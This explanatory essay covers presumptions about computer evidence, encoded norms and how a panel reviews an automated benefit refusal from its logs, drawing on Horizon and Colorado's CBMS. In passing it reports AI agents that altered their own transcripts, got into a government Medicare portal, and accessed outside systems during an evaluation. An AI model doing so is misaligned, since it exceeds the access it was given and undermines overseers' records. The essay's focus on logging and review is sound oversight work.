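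Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law firm puts the number for the preceding 11 years at 90, so convictions per year rose about sevenfold. Such a large rise in dishonesty among subpostmasters should have seemed odd, but each court was trying only one defendant.

Throughout this period the Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust". A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) the High Court examined the system. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and he rejected the claim that the original version was robust.

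The court also had to decide whether anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts, which the Post Office had denied for years. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version of the software, they could even insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch. An entry in the accounts could therefore have come from the subpostmaster, a bug or a Fujitsu engineer, and the subpostmaster could not tell which.

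Better cryptography would have solved only part of this. If each subpostmaster had held a private key and signed the branch's transactions with it, a transaction from Fujitsu would have stood out because it lacked the signature. A hash chain with outside witnesses would have revealed later edits. But if the branch's own terminal had recorded a payment twice, both entries would have carried valid signatures and correct hashes. Prosecutors could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had tampered with the record, even though it was wrong.

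Disclosure would have helped more. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not see and did not tell the people it prosecuted. Courts began overturning convictions in December 2020, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more on 24 May 2024.

Even that did not settle the matter, because some branches had used an earlier program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised doubts about Capture, the Post Office had no information on it, and campaigners had to piece together the details with people who came forward. He told the House of Lords in March 2026 that fewer than 30 Capture cases were outstanding and that the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing it. One of the people involved has died,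 and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the prosecutions easier because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut this, and the party relying on the computer evidence must then prove that it is sound. In practice, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed for a rebuttal, so a subpostmaster could say that the computer must be wrong but could not identify the bug.

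Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced statement out of court unless someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly at all material times. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. The Post Office had argued for this change, according to Solicitors Journal. The article also cites Paul Marshall's criticism that the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Horizon contradicted both assumptions, since its bugs produced plausible figures while the subpostmasters were using the system correctly.

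Still, the presumption has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep a speeding case from having to begin with an expert report on the police station's clock. In 2024 the government objected to a change, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent and that a new burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, later replied that evidence so pervasive cannot be allowed to stand above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). It is also unclear how many of the convictions would have failed under section 69, since a prosecutor who concealed known bugs might also have certified that the system was operating properly.

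The Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from EWI, a body for expert witnesses, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not what a device merely captures or records. This distinction is hard to apply to a log. The benefit office's figure of 1,550 euros is clearly generated. An entry recording that the caseworker signed at 14:20 looks like a plain recording, but a programmer chose what counts as signing and whose name goes with it. Horizon's shortfalls were also calculated, but the faults could lie in the underlying transactions.

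On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. That seems a sensible answer to the government's objection, because routine evidence would pass without a hearing. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression from his own meeting that the minister would use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, instead of legislation.

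When that debate ended, the presumption was still in force and the content of the new rules was undecided. Arbuthnot asked whether civil courts would follow. Kidron, who called the plan a "quick fix", asked how anyone could dispute a computer's output without access to the system that produced it. Her question is the harder one, because a right to challenge evidence is little use to someone who cannot inspect its source.

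Other countries require more. Arbuthnot relayed a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He added that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. These one-line summaries reveal little about how strictly the courts apply the rules.

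The United States has also hesitated. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. The party offering the output would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that suit the facts of the case. Critics feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely, and that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. In June 2026 the responsible committee sent the proposal back for more work, as the National Law Review reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

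### Who writes the log

Cryptography does not make a log entry accurate. If the claims system counts the returned deposit as earnings and logs an average income of 1,550 euros, the figure will be wrong even if the office chains the entry, signs it and gives its fingerprint to three outsiders. The panel therefore has to know who or what wrote each entry, and whether the system the entry describes, or that system's owner, could have altered it.

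The claims system should not keep the only record of its own behaviour. It can send its entries to a separate logging service, run by different administrators, where it can add entries but not edit or delete them. This matters even more for an agent that can reach its own records, as the altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident illustrate. The logging service still depends on what the claims system sends it, so for important steps it should also get information from other sources. The mail system can record that the letter was sent, and the tax register can record that someone looked up the claimant.

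The software company's position is similar to Fujitsu's. Its engineers may need access to live claims to fix problems, and someone who can repair a record can usually change it in other ways. The office should make them use their own logins, never a caseworker's, and every intervention should leave an entry that the company cannot remove. The panel should also ask for the company's list of known faults, since an intact log of the claimant's case would not show that the model had already miscounted deposits in other cases.

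The office has an interest in the outcome of the appeal, so someone outside its control, such as the city's auditor, should hold the daily root. That would show whether the log has changed since March. To find out whether the 1,550 euros is correct, the panel has to check payment records. The claimant's bank and her previous landlord's bank both have a record of the 1,200 euros, which neither the office nor the software company can edit.

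## Norms written as rules a machine can check

The log can show that the benefit office sent a refusal at 16:05 on 10 March, but not that anyone did wrong by sending it. To establish that, the panel has to compare the log entries with a standard, such as a statute or the office's manual. A standard written precisely enough for a program to make the comparison is called an encoded norm. A program can check all 3,000 claims a month against it, whereas the panel sees only the claims that people appeal.

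### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

A permission allows an act, a prohibition forbids it, and a duty requires it. Logicians often reduce the three to one: a prohibition on sending a letter is a duty not to send it, and a permission to send it means no such duty applies. Many norms also need a condition and a deadline. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act under shared rules. It uses conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions, as a compromise between what a norm can express and how easily a program can reason about it.

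Some duties arise only when someone breaks another duty. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation, gives the example of a train passenger who should buy a ticket before boarding. A passenger who boards without one should pay a fine, and if he refuses, the guard should put him off the train. A checker that only tests whether the passenger obeyed every norm can't distinguish one who paid the fine from one who refused, since both boarded without a ticket. It has to record the missing ticket and then monitor for the payment.

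### One norm, two sequences of events

Suppose the benefit office adopts this norm: no refusal may be sent unless an authorised caseworker has approved it after opening the evidence file, and any breach must be corrected within five days. This norm combines a prohibition that has an exception with a duty that begins only when somebody breaks the prohibition.

To encode it, a programmer has to say which log entries count. If a refusal goes out at time s, it complies when the log contains one caseworker, c, and two earlier times, o and a, such that:

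1. c opened the evidence file for this claim at time o;
2. c approved this exact version of the letter at time a;
3. c was on the list of authorised caseworkers at time a;
4. the times are in the right order, o < a < s.

If no caseworker meets all four conditions, the program records a breach at time s and requires a correction entry by s plus five days. The table applies this rule to the cleaner's claim and another from the same week, using invented times.

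| Step | Cleaner's claim | Other claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sent (s) | 10 March, 16:05 | 11 March, 10:30 |
| Caseworker approved this version (a) | 10 March, 14:20 | 11 March, 09:40 |
| Authorised at that time? | Yes | Yes |
| Same caseworker opened the file (o) | 10 March, 14:11 | 11 March, 09:52 |
| Is o < a < s? | Yes | No, she opened the file 12 minutes after approving |
| Result | Compliant | Breach on 11 March, 10:30 |
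| Correction due | None | 16 March, 10:30 |
| Letter withdrawn | Not required | 18 March, 09:15, so a second breach |

The cleaner's refusal passes even though it was wrong, because the norm covers who approved the letter and when but has no condition about deposits. The other refusal fails, although the claimant may well have earned too much. The check finds only breaches of this norm, so somebody has to write a separate rule for the income calculation.

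The second breach is easy to miss because the office logs nothing when the deadline passes at 10:30 on 16 March. A checker that runs only when a new entry arrives will not detect the breach at that moment, so it also needs a clock. A missing approval may also be only a logging failure. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) proposes monitors that reconstruct actions they did not observe. Reconstruction is reasonable for a letter that has clearly reached the claimant, but risky for an approval, because the office would be inferring that its own caseworker had done her duty.

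The programmer also chose to count calendar days in the table, which the norm had left open. If the table had counted working days, the weekend would have moved the deadline to 10:30 on 18 March, and the office would have met it with more than an hour to spare.

### Blocking a breach or responding to it

An office can apply this norm in two ways. The claims system could disable the "send" button until all four conditions hold, which researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation. Or it could let the letter go out, then detect any breach and respond to it, which they call enforcement. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats this choice as a decision about system architecture. The choice is hard to reverse once staff depend on the software.

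Regimentation protects the claimant better because the improper refusal never reaches her. But it also prevents the caseworker from breaking the rule for a good reason. *Governing Governance* gives the example of having to speed in an emergency. In the benefit office, the program that displays evidence files might be down when a claimant needs a written refusal to apply to an emergency fund that closes that night. With enforcement, the caseworker could send the letter and record her reason, and her supervisor could judge it the next morning. Regimentation would work nearly as well if a supervisor could lift the block by signing a waiver that goes into the audit trail.

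Some duties are beyond regimentation. Software can stop a letter, but it cannot make a manager correct one within five days; it can only remind her and then alert someone above her. Nor can it make anyone read. If the button works as soon as the caseworker has opened the file, some caseworkers will open it for a second and close it again, and the log will contain a compliant sequence each time. (Whether that would satisfy the legal test of human involvement is a different matter.)

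### Forms of encoded norm

Access-control languages decide whether a person or program may do a particular thing now. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) names XACML and its successors Open Policy Agent and Cedar. They can rank competing rules, for example by letting a denial override a permission, which makes them a natural choice for the disabled button. But each evaluates the rules currently in force. If the panel used such a system in October to check the March refusal, the system would apply October's rules unless the office had kept the March rules and reloaded them.

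Legislation written as code calculates what a person is legally entitled to. New Zealand started a programme for this in 2018, and Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since the same year. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code and built a compliance tool on it. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for writing law as code, which pairs each paragraph of a law with its own piece of code. The language lets a general rule apply unless an exception displaces it, which is how lawyers usually write. For example, "payments into the account count as income" could be the general rule and "a returned deposit does not" the exception.

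Legal rules written as code can expose errors in other code. Catala and OpenFisca are both systems in which experts encode tax and benefit rules by hand. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a Catala version of the French family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule that OpenFisca had left out.

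Business-process compliance checking compares a whole sequence of events with the order that the rules allow, as in the check on the two claims. The method suits norms about who must act before whom. It works on past events, so an auditor can run it in October on the entries from March. It does not show whether 1,550 euros was the right amount, which has to be checked using legislation written as code.

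AI companies also write norms for their models in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, so a user cannot cancel a rule set by the company. Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on explained values and the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. A program cannot check most of this exactly. Suppose the instructions to the office's drafting model include "do not accuse claimants of dishonesty". A program could search drafts for the word "concealed", but it would miss "she chose not to mention". A second language model could judge each draft and would catch more, but its verdict would be an opinion that might change if the office ran the check again.

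Language models reason unreliably about rules even when the rules are already in formal logic. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared models with a solver, a program that derives only what follows from the formulas, on legal statements in logical notation. The models' answers differed from the solver's, and the solver more often found that the information was insufficient. That result is useful when an office is deciding whether to refuse rent help, because the office can then ask the claimant about the payment.

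A model can also learn its rules from examples, without anyone writing them down. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions an American state agency that claimed its AI system for benefits had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Such a system might decide many cases correctly, but a panel would have no text to compare with the law.

### How accurately language models write the rules

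Encoding a law by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. How well the models do depends heavily on the test.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tests whether GPT-5.1 can write the decision tables behind a Dutch government portal where people find out whether they need an environmental permit. The model received the legal articles, one example from another activity, and a list of the inputs and outputs. Graus ran its tables and the official ones on the same 13,080 combinations of inputs, covering 58 activities. On average, they agreed in 51–53% of cases. The best of five attempts per activity matched the official tables completely for 19 of the 58. The test is harsh because rare combinations count as much as common ones and the model ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Still, an office would need to check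 such tables before using them.

Looking at the tables would not be enough to check them. For the rules on wind turbine noise, the generated version had nearly the same structure as the official one, with a similarity of 0.85 out of 1, but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. For the rules on alarm systems, the structure was quite different, but every answer matched.

Bae reports much higher figures for a Korean law that defines small and medium enterprises. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its rules agreed with Bae's hand-written version in 98.9% of cases, but with the status companies had disclosed in their annual reports in only 89.0%. Bae's version agreed with the disclosures in 89.1% of cases, partly because it leaves out the law's ownership criteria. The disclosures are the companies' own assessments and also contain errors, so 89% does not measure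 legal correctness. But the gap between 98.9% and 89.0% shows how a test can make rules look more accurate than they are. If the benefit office's programmer also writes the test answers, rules that misread the law will pass whenever the answers contain the same misreading.

Without any legal text, Gemini's rules already agreed with Bae's in 93.9% of cases, so most of the 98.9% agreement came from easy cases or from the model's training. One set of rules, written from the current law alone, gave the right result for some years by applying the wrong provision. A claimant whose refusal cited that provision would have good reason to object.

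Other studies had more success with smaller or more structured tasks. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach laws of 13 American states into Python code, and nearly all of the code compiled. This shows that a computer can run the code, but checking that it agrees with the statute requires separate tests. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from a single policy sentence five times. All five versions passed six hidden test cases, two of them only after a syntax error was corrected. The same study also planted structural faults in sets of rules. Ordinary programs found every fault, but language models reviewing a set of 64 rules noticed a rule that could never apply in only two or three of ten attempts. It seems sensible to let a model write the first draft and use conventional software to look for contradictions and rules that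 can never apply.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that the rules its pipeline produced closely matched rules people had written, but warns that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. It also notes that its compact rule language might not capture constraints involving time. The benefit office's norm consists largely of such constraints: the file must come before the approval, the approval before the letter, and the correction within five days.

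### The objection that programmers make policy

The main objection to encoded norms is that they let whoever writes the code make policy, because the law often leaves a term or sentence open to more than one reading. Even laws that look like arithmetic can be ambiguous. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of the Italian electoral law to the votes cast in 2022 and found that the choice of reading changed which deputies won seats.

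A program needs a definite result in each case, so encoding a norm means choosing a reading. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine versions of ten EU provisions, all written by language models, and used a solver to find cases where the versions gave different results. Some of the differences matched controversies in the legal commentary. In a study of the Australian Copyright Act that Bae describes, even legally trained coders arrived at different rules unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

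The person who chooses how to interpret a rule when coding it usually has no authority to do so. A legislature delegates decisions to an agency because of the agency's expertise, and the agency has to follow a procedure when it makes rules. A programmer who decides that "five days" means calendar days has followed no such procedure and may not realise there was a decision to make. The programmer's choice then applies to every claimant, whereas a caseworker's mistaken reading affects only her own cases.

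Finally, outsiders can see the published regulation and the letters, but not the code in between. If all this is right, the programmer has made policy that nobody debated and hardly anyone can find.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) provides the best-known evidence. Colorado introduced a computer system for public benefits in 2004, and programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September of that year and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another excluded phone bills from the expenses of households applying for food stamps. Some errors instead gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and calculations in the hundreds of thousands, even though caseworkers reviewed and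 finalised them.

The cancer rule stayed in the system for about two years after a newspaper reported it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered invented data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the faults. This is a serious drawback of building a rule into software that staff cannot overrule. Staff who want to help a claimant have to falsify the record, and an auditor who later reads it will find false information.

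The Colorado case supports only part of the objection. Few of Citron's examples depend on a term that is open to interpretation. Federal rules plainly made telephone charges deductible, and the programmers got it wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes the erroneous rules in such systems mostly to mistake or inattention. According to a 2005 auditor's report, the contractor had not assessed the risk that the system would not comply with the law. Better testing would probably have prevented many of the 900 errors without anyone having to settle a question of interpretation.

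Citron could count the incorrect rules because the system stored its rules in decision tables and the state kept notes of each correction, so a lawyer could compare the old rule with the statute. Individual claimants had less information, because the system kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision.

The state's trouble with the system has continued. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a brief by a Colorado advocacy group, cites a 2023 audit in which more than 85% of people who lost benefits for not providing information had never been told what was missing. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application could take a caseworker through 80 screens. In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly passed a law that provides for replacing the technology with modular systems built on published, open standards.

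### Versions, published readings and procedural regularity

One reply to the objection is that encoding does fix a reading, but the choice doesn't have to be hidden or made by a programmer. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Accountable Algorithms* that agencies publish guidance for developers and give software an expiry date, so that somebody has to reconsider it. The benefit office could publish a one-page reading with its code, stating that "five days" means working days from the date of the letter and that a returned deposit is not income. A councillor could then object to the reading without knowing how to program.

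In Korea, a government ministry publishes dated interpretations of the rules that Bae encoded. Officials generally follow these interpretations, but courts are not bound by them. None covers a disputed sentence about companies that had qualified under the old rules. It can be read as either allowing them a three-year grace period once their special status ended or never allowing one. Company disclosures favoured the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice made a difference. This is evidence of how companies applied the sentence, but it cannot settle what the sentence means. The dispute affected less than 2% of cases (189 of 10,901), so a program could apply both readings, decide the cases where they agree, and pass the rest to a person.

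Versioning lets a reviewer apply the rules that were in force on the relevant date, but the versions must also record transitional clauses. In Bae's study, replacing the old revenue limits with those of 2025 changed only 3.5% of the decisions about company size. A transitional clause in an addendum to the law mattered more. It let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, and modelling it raised agreement with the disclosures for 2015–2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. If the city raised its income limit to 1,500 euros in July but kept the old limit for claims filed before then, a reviewer who checked only the current table would apply the wrong figure to the March claim.

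Kroll and colleagues also define a standard for the process as a whole. Procedural regularity means that an organisation makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. Technical tools can help to guarantee four things:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the complete rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
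- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- If the process uses random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result can control them.

The office can help meet the requirement to fix the rule in advance by lodging a fingerprint of its income rules with the city's auditor before they take effect. Results are harder to reproduce with a language model, which may write a different draft from the same form. It is safer to have ordinary code calculate the average income and to use the model only to write the letter around the result. A person or program still has to recognise the 1,200 euros as a returned deposit.

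Procedural regularity does not make a rule correct, as Kroll and colleagues make clear. Colorado could have recorded its cancer rule in advance, applied it to every patient and reproduced each refusal perfectly, and the rule could still have been wrong. Regularity helps a claimant because it moves the dispute from what happened in her case to what the rule should be, and a successful challenge would help everyone the rule affected.

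Citron also warns that agencies may come to prefer policies that are easy to program, even when there are strong reasons for more nuanced ones, and publishing the rules does not solve this problem. She cites an account from Massachusetts of IT specialists talking officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. The benefit office could, for example, count every payment into a claimant's account as income. That rule would be simple to encode, version and publish, but the cleaner would still get no help with her rent.

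## Reviewing a past decision from its record

A program can check 3,000 refusals against one norm, but the panel hearing the cleaner's appeal in October has to find out how the office came to send one particular letter. It may have to go back as far as the decision to buy the system. Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if the organisation has recorded enough of it for an outsider to trace how a decision was made. They derive the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies.

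### From commissioning to consequences

English courts were judging opaque decisions long before computers made any, since nobody can directly observe an official's reasoning either. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, the courts examine whether the official reached the decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider everything relevant, ignore anything irrelevant and rely on accurate facts. They can take advice but cannot hand the whole decision to someone else, and they must avoid even the appearance of bias.

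Under these principles the cleaner would have at least two arguments. The office relied on an inaccurate fact when it treated her deposit as earnings, and the caseworker may have handed the decision to the model if she simply signed whatever it drafted. A reviewer can assess both arguments from the model's input, its output, and what the caseworker did next, without anyone having to explain how the model works.

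Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers the reasons for wanting a system, the risk assessment and the purchase. Model building covers data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, daily use and the consequences. Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of their results. They argue that other descriptions of machine learning tend to leave out the purchase, the risk assessment, the consequences and the audit. In the benefit office, minutes from the previous autumn might show that managers bought the system to clear a backlog and never asked how it handled one-off payments.

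They want records to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, rather than exhaustive. If the office sent the panel a year of raw logs and three editions of the staff manual, these would explain very little. A partial record can also mislead the panel about where the fault lies. If the office recorded only what the model and the caseworker did, the panel would probably blame one of them, even if the fault lay in instructions someone else wrote.

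Traceability and auditability both overlap with this idea. Traceability usually means being able to reconstruct how a system was working at a given time. Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that records should also establish how people built the system and for what purpose, so that a reader can understand why it behaves as it does. Verma, Padh and Thelisson define auditability in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards. They treat reviewability as another version of the same idea.

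That merger obscures the fact that a system can meet its standard and still get the cleaner's claim wrong. Suppose the standard requires the system to calculate income correctly in 98% of claims, and an auditor finds that it does so in 99%. The system passes, but about 30 people a month still get a wrong figure. This kind of audit helps the councillor decide whether to keep the system, but the panel has to decide whether the cleaner is one of those 30.

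In administrative law, a court that reviews only the process may send a decision back without saying what the right answer was. But the appeal panel can overturn the refusal, so it also needs the records that establish the claimant's true income.

### Fixing the version in force

The panel first has to establish which version of each item applied, and the relevant dates differ. It needs the model, its instructions and the claimant's file as they stood at 14:02 on 9 March, when the system produced the draft, and the staff manual as it stood on 10 March, when the caseworker signed. Which income limit applies is a legal question, and it could be the one in force on the date of the claim.

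The log lists model version 3.2, instructions version 12 and income rules version 4. These numbers are useful only if somebody kept those versions. The software company may have kept model version 3.2 after replacing it in June. But if the company rents its models from a larger developer, it may have had no say in when the developer retired that version.

A list of versions can also be incomplete. Suppose a separate program converted the scanned bank statements into text before the model received them, and the log does not list that program. If the conversion dropped the words "deposit returned", the panel would wrongly blame the model. The panel could find the error by comparing the original scans with the converted text, but only if the office had kept both.

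### Putting the events in order

On 10 March the caseworker approved the letter nine minutes after opening the evidence file. A gap between two entries is only a period in which the system recorded nothing, so a reviewer cannot tell from it how long she spent on the evidence. She may have spent all nine minutes on it, or she may have been on the phone for eight of them.

The panel also wants to know when the office or the company learned of the error. That requires separate dates for the error, its discovery and the notice to the people affected. If the company replaced the model in June because it had noticed the problem with deposits, it could have warned the office four months before the appeal.

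These dates were far apart in the case of the OpenAI agent that got into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. The table uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
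| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day more before the email because it was still 18 June in the United States.)

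The longest delay came before anyone noticed the incident. OpenAI presumably had the agent's records from the first day, but it found the incident only through a later review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The 29 days between the internal note and the email are harder to excuse, since the portal was online with the same weakness throughout. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email, although it had OpenAI's description to work from. The agency was also slow. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the minister responsible admitted that the agency could manage it better.

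Services Australia's security team checked OpenAI's account against the agency's own logs to see whether the agent had done anything the email left out. The benefit office should do the same if the software company ever reports a fault, because a company has reasons to describe its own error narrowly.

### Comparing the events with the norms

Once the versions and the order are settled, the panel can compare what happened with what should have happened. The refusal followed the office's norm on approvals but not the income rules, because without the deposit the claimant's average income is below the limit.

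This may be enough to decide the appeal. The panel needs only the bank statements, the rule on deposits and some arithmetic to conclude that the claimant was entitled to help. It would be wrong to make her wait while experts test a language model. The remaining steps are for finding out who made the error and whether it affected others.

A comparison can go wrong if the panel uses facts or rules from the wrong date. Suppose that in April the claimant sent in a letter from her previous landlord confirming that the 1,200 euros was her deposit. The panel can use the letter to decide what she was owed, but it cannot blame the caseworker for not considering it in March, before it was written. Similarly, suppose the office responded to complaints in the summer by telling caseworkers to query every large one-off payment. That instruction is a sensible standard for decisions made in July, but the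 caseworker could not have followed it in March.

Compliance with some norms also leaves no trace in the log. The panel can check from timestamps that the caseworker opened the file, but it needs a different kind of evidence to determine whether she exercised her own judgement.

### Replaying the output

Next, an expert can test the model's behaviour by giving it the same file, instructions and settings and seeing what it drafts. A different draft does not prove that the stored one was forged. If the panel only wants to know what the caseworker saw, this test is unnecessary, because the office stored the original draft.

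Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing has changed. An expert can reduce this variation by setting the model to always choose the most probable word, but some may remain because shared hardware can round numbers slightly differently depending on what else it is processing. One replay is therefore weak evidence, whether or not its output matches the original.

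It is better to run the file many times and count how often the error recurs. If 60 of 100 runs treat the deposit as income, the March error was not a one-off, and the model probably made the same error for other claimants with returned deposits. Five runs without the error show very little. Even after 100, the model could still be making the error up to about 3% of the time, because at that rate 100 clean runs in a row would occur about once in 20 attempts.

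The largest obstacle arises when nobody can run the original model any more. The office might offer to replay the file on the newer version, which would show how the claim would have fared in October. A correct draft from that version would not justify the refusal, nor would an incorrect one prove that version 3.2 made the same mistake for the same reason.

An agent's run is even harder to replay because the world it acted on has since changed. The tax register now contains new entries, and a careless replay would email the landlord again. The expert would need an isolated copy of the agent's environment in which each tool returns the answer it gave in March.

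### Interviewing the people

The caseworker may not remember this claim by October, and if she does, the appeal has given her a reason to remember it favourably. Before showing her the log, it seems wise to ask what she usually did with a draft, because people tend to fit their memories to a document in front of them.

An interview can still reveal facts that no system recorded. She might explain that her supervisor had told the team to leave calculations to the software, or that the button for rejecting a draft sent the claim to the back of a six-week queue. Either answer would shift attention from her to her managers. The panel should then speak to the supervisor, to whoever approved the system, and to an engineer at the software company who knows why it replaced version 3.2.

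When her account differs from her entry of 10 March, the entry usually deserves more weight because she wrote it before anyone complained. English courts likewise distrust reasons that an authority first gives after someone challenges its decision. But an entry chosen from a drop-down menu, such as "wording corrected", may be only the closest option available.

### From sequence to cause

Even a complete record shows the order of events but not which of them affected the decision. It does rule out some possible causes, since a document that the model never received cannot have influenced the draft. Finding out which of the remaining possibilities mattered requires an experiment.

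One thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. An expert can test this by changing one element, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again. For example, the expert could delete the deposit from the claimant's file to see whether it was decisive, or label the payment more clearly to see whether the model had misread the bank's wording.

Suppose the office suspects that the error came from the company's change of instructions from version 11 to version 12 on 2 March. The expert runs the cleaner's file 100 times with each version. The model counts the deposit as income in 4 runs with the old instructions and 71 with the new ones. If the new instructions prevented none of the errors the old ones would have produced, the change caused 67 of the 71 errors, or about 94%. That would be strong evidence that it caused the error in her draft, though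 hers could still be one of the few that would have gone wrong anyway.

The experiment requires the old model, both sets of instructions and the original file. Asking the newer model why the deposit counted as income can't replace the experiment, because the model would generate a new explanation that might sound convincing without describing how the March draft came about.

A refusal can also have more than one cause. This one would not have gone out if the model had calculated correctly or if the caseworker had corrected the figure. Nobody can rerun her review, so evidence about her part has to come from comparison, for example with drafts containing similar errors that she or her colleagues handled that month. Finding two causes does not reduce anyone's responsibility, since either the company or the office could have prevented the refusal alone.

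When a large model misbehaves, METR wants investigators to ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause. It suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These tests follow the same logic as swapping the instructions, but they cost more than any benefit office would spend on a rent claim.

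### How long to keep the record

All of this is possible only if the records still exist in October. Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to retain the automatically generated logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. For systems that assess benefit claims, these duties and Article 12 apply from 2 December 2027.

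An office that kept the logs from 10 March for only the six-month minimum would have deleted them on 10 September, about a month before the cleaner appealed. She could argue that a period shorter than the time for appeals cannot suit the purpose of deciding benefit claims, and the wording supports her. But an office in a hurry will probably notice the six-month figure before the requirement that the period suit the purpose.

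The articles also cover only automatic logs, not the caseworker's reasons or the minutes of the decision to buy the system, and they do not require anyone to keep a retired model working. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years. In 2035 an authority could therefore still read how the system was supposed to calculate income, but the record of how it processed the cleaner's claim would be long gone.

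Errors can take more than six months to surface even when nobody appeals. In January 2026, an early version of one of Anthropic's Claude models accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the company did not find out until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find this and three similar cases. Had Anthropic deleted its transcripts after six months, the January transcript would have been gone by August.

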